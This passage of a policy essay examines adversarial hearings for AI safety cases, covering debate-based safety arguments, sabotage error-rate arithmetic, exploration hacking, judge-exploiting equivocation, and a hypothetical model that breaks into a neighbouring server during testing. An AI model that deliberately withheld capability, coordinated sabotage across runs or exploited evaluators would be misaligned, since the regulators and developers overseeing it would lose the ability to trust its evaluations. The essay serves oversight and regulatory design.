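The fourth claim relies on arithmetic. Suppose each of the agent's actions has a 1% chance of being bad, independently of the others, and a run has 1,000 actions. An average run then contains ten bad actions, so if effective sabotage takes at least 50, a single run will almost never contain enough. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if a hostile system had chosen it to do the most damage. But the argument fails if runs can coordinate, because five runs with ten bad actions each would reach 50.

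It also fails where a single bad action could be disastrous, so this safety case covers only what Buhl and colleagues call low-stakes settings. They say the low-stakes condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

A regulator would find some of the claims much easier to check than others:

| Claim | What the regulator would have to verify |
|---|---|
| The agent plays well | That it isn't avoiding strong moves to stop training from reinforcing them |
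| Playing well means being right | That the debate rules reward truth, and that the judges don't share a bias |
| The error rate stays low | That debates and retraining continue as often as the developer promised |
| Few errors can't do much harm | That the data centre is sealed, that runs can't coordinate, and that the developer hasn't missed a way to cause harm |

An inspector could check the third claim from the developer's records, and much of the fourth by visiting the data centre. The first claim is the hardest to check. Training can only reinforce moves that a debater tries, so if a debater never used a strong counterargument, it would never learn to use it, and people would never find out that it worked. Researchers call this exploration hacking. One proposed check is to freeze one debater, keep training its opponent and see how much the frozen debater's score falls. A small fall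 would be some evidence that it hadn't been holding back. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

The second claim requires a mathematical proof about the debate rules and evidence about the human judges the system learns from. Random mistakes by judges should cancel out over many debates, but shared mistakes won't. A developer could look for shared mistakes by holding trial debates on questions with known answers, although judges who do well in mathematics might do worse on questions whose answers nobody can check.

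A debater might also exploit a loophole that a lawyer would recognise, using "safe" to mean "passed our tests" in one step of an argument and "harmless" in another. Each step could look fine to a judge who saw only that step. Prover-estimator debate, the set of rules Buhl and colleagues had in mind, doesn't penalise this trick, although some other versions of debate do. To handle arguments too long to check, the same rules rely on the stability condition that Barnes criticised. Buhl and colleagues note that if a question doesn't meet the condition, the system gives no answer, which is safe but not useful.

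They conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques". A regulator who received a safety case like this in 2026 should therefore reject it, or at least not rely on it alone.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a broader objection to this line of research. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, but AI researchers have mostly written safety cases to justify a system after building it. A safety case written that late gives a developer little reason to change the design.

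Even so, the format would suit a hearing. Developers who use it have to list "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine their evidence, and explain why each one isn't a concern. A challenger could start with that list and look for defeaters the developer had left out. The challenger would still be needed, because in this scheme the developer runs the debates, trains the model that imitates human judges and writes the safety case.

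### One hearing, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can work unattended on a customer's computers. It claims that the model won't break into anyone else's. Its main evidence is 10,000 test runs without a single break-in. A law that required adversarial review might handle the claim like this:

1. *Filing.* The developer submits its claim, its evidence, a list of every relevant test it has run and the best case it can make against itself.
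2. *Appointment.* The regulator picks a challenger and pays her out of a fee on all large developers. Illinois already makes large developers share the cost of administering its law.
3. *Access.* The challenger gets six weeks with the model, the logs and the developer's staff. She can run her own tests and raise new issues.
4. *Narrowing.* The two sides write down what they agree on and where exactly they disagree.
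5. *Hearing.* A panel of three, two of them with technical training, questions both sides together for two days.
6. *Decision.* Within two weeks, the panel approves the release, approves it with limits or refuses it.

The developer has the burden of proof. If the panel thinks approving a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, it should approve a model only when it is more than 90% sure the model is safe.

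The challenger might first attack the statistics. If the model broke into other computers in 3 runs out of every 10,000, a test of 10,000 runs would still have about a 5% chance of finding nothing, because 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A rate that high is therefore unlikely but hard to rule out, and it would mean 300 break-ins a month if customers ran the model a million times a month. The developer's figure was accurate, but it doesn't show that the model is safe at that scale.

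She might then read the logs and notice that the developer nearly always gave the model the passwords it needed. When she runs 500 tests in which a password is missing, the model gets into a neighbouring company's server twice. The panel can watch recordings of both runs and have its own staff repeat the test, so it doesn't have to decide which expert sounds more trustworthy. It might approve the model on condition that a person confirms every connection to a computer outside the customer's network.

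This is a favourable example because the fault was easy to demonstrate once someone had found it. The five premises point to harder cases.

### Evidence that only the developer has

The first premise is that opposed interests bring out the evidence. The developer's control over its logs and model weights is a serious obstacle to this, because a challenger can't ask for a worrying test result if she doesn't know that anyone ran the test. This is the problem of private information from Block and colleagues' experiment.

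The regulator could help the challenger identify missing evidence by making developers register each safety test before they run it. If the register shows 40 tests and the developer hands over results from 35, the challenger can ask for the other five. If the developer never produces them, the panel can count their absence against it, as the judge does in Shin's model. Employees can also provide information. Illinois protects those responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities.

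A developer could still try things out informally and register only the tests it expected to pass. An inspector who can search the company's systems, as the inspector general could search the FBI's files in the Carter Page case, is more likely to catch this than a challenger who asks for documents. A law could have inspectors gather the evidence and then give the file to a challenger, who would argue about what it means. This division of roles fits what Damaska was willing to conclude from the experiment on biased judges.

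### A challenger with the industry's interests

The second premise requires the two sides to be reasonably well matched. The people best able to challenge a new model will often have worked for an AI developer or hope to work for one. Philadelphia's appointed lawyers showed the risk of letting a defender's next contract depend on someone who would prefer that the defender cause less trouble.

Lawmakers have been fairly relaxed about auditors' independence from the companies they audit. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to the legislature's summary, the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one while taking part in the audit. In Illinois, an auditor that wants to be hired again the next year depends on the developer to choose it.

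A regulator could do better by choosing the challenger itself, paying her properly and barring her from working for the developer for a couple of years. A flat fee would give her little reason to work hard, and a bonus for every blocked release would reward the kind of bluffing that Kenton and colleagues saw in their trained critics. A bonus for each serious fault that the panel's staff can reproduce would be safer, though it would encourage her to look for faults that are easy to demonstrate.

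Inspection has the same problem, because auditors come from the same small group of people. If anything, the objection is stronger against an auditor chosen by the company than against a challenger chosen by the state.

Everyone in the field shares some interests. They may all rely on the same standard test, including the challenger, who built a reputation partly by helping to design it. Neither side would then want to tell the panel that the test is worthless, just as neither the town nor the firm wanted to discuss the ground survey. Letting outsiders submit written objections would help, as long as the panel had to answer the specific ones.

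The challenger's tools could also be too weak. She will probably use AI systems to read the logs and design tests, and the developer may have a better one. Irving worried about the same mismatch in prover-estimator debate. She could use the model under review to look for its own faults, but then she would be trusting the system she is supposed to be testing.

### A panel that cannot follow the dispute

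A recording of a break-in won't settle every dispute. The two sides might disagree about what certain patterns in the model's internal activity mean, and a panel that couldn't follow the argument might prefer the calmer speaker, which would undermine the third premise.

Appointing technical members helps. So does the burden of proof, unless so few developers can meet it that officials start to accept weaker proof.

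Regulators, unlike courts, could measure how good the panel is. Researchers can deliberately train a model with a hidden fault. A regulator could put such models through practice hearings alongside sound ones, without telling the panel which are which, and count the panel's mistakes. If the panel did no better with a challenger than without one, the regulator should drop the challenger. Some faults would be easier to build into test models than others, so a good score wouldn't guarantee good decisions about a new kind of danger.

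Supporters of inspection can argue that an expert inspector understands the evidence and can reach a view without having to persuade a panel. However, someone in authority still has to decide whether to act on her report, and may understand it no better than the panel would. That person also hears only one account, like the judge in a consultancy experiment, although a good inspector is at least trying to be right.

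### Trade secrets and speed

The fourth premise requires evidence the panel can check, and some of that evidence will be secret. Illinois lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers can also require auditors to work on site and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. An auditor might manage under those conditions, but a challenger who couldn't take notes would struggle to prepare a case.

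The surveillance court's amici show that outsiders can argue about secret material in a closed hearing. The documents and the challenger's notes could stay in a secure room at the developer's offices, and the panel could publish its decision with the sensitive parts removed. Unfortunately, this would rule out rival developers as challengers, even though they have the skill, the computers and a strong motive. Inspection would expose the secrets to perhaps half a dozen fewer people than adversarial review, but the developer already trusts far more of its own employees with them.

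Speed is a more serious problem for the fifth premise, that an institution can supply the contest. The hearing described above would take about ten weeks if nobody asked for more time, but the aspartame dispute lasted more than five years. A developer that updates its models every few months could have a replacement ready before the panel ruled on the previous model.

A law could limit hearings to models above a capability threshold, hold both sides to fixed deadlines and let a developer reuse findings that still apply to the next version. Even then, a hearing before release would miss some dangers. Buhl and colleagues imagine a research agent that never leaves its developer's data centre, so no release would trigger a hearing. Illinois lawmakers had this problem in mind when they required developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. An inspector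 present throughout the year can follow a model from training to retirement, which also fits how other industries use safety cases.

Together, these objections strongly support making inspection the normal method. A regulator could then hold a hearing only when the inspector and the developer disagree about something important, or when an outsider raises a specific objection backed by evidence. That would save time and limit hearings to questions that two sides can argue about. It would miss cases where the inspector and the developer agree and are both wrong, so the regulator should also send a few randomly chosen undisputed cases to a challenger.

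### A fair hearing that changes nothing

A hearing could be useless and still make people trust the result. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*. In two experiments, 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions they read about. A human made some of the decisions, an algorithm made others, and a human made the rest after reviewing the algorithm's recommendation.

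People generally see decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by human judges. Adding a human reviewer, even one who did very little, removed this gap among White and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token human review makes people accept an algorithm whose decisions are seriously flawed.

The experiments were about court decisions, and participants rated human reviewers, not challengers at a safety hearing. The results still give a reason to worry about Article 14, since a company could satisfy the public with an overseer who approves whatever the system recommends. An adversarial hearing might win even more undeserved trust, because Thibaut and Walker found that people tend to like adversarial procedure. For example, a challenger with two days to prepare and no access to the logs could cross-examine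 the developer on camera, lose, and leave the public more confident in the model.

The public can't tell whether a review was thorough by how fair it looks. A law that required hearings should also require the regulator to publish how long challengers had to examine each model, what the developer refused to show them, how many faults they found, and how often the panel approved a model in which researchers had hidden a fault.
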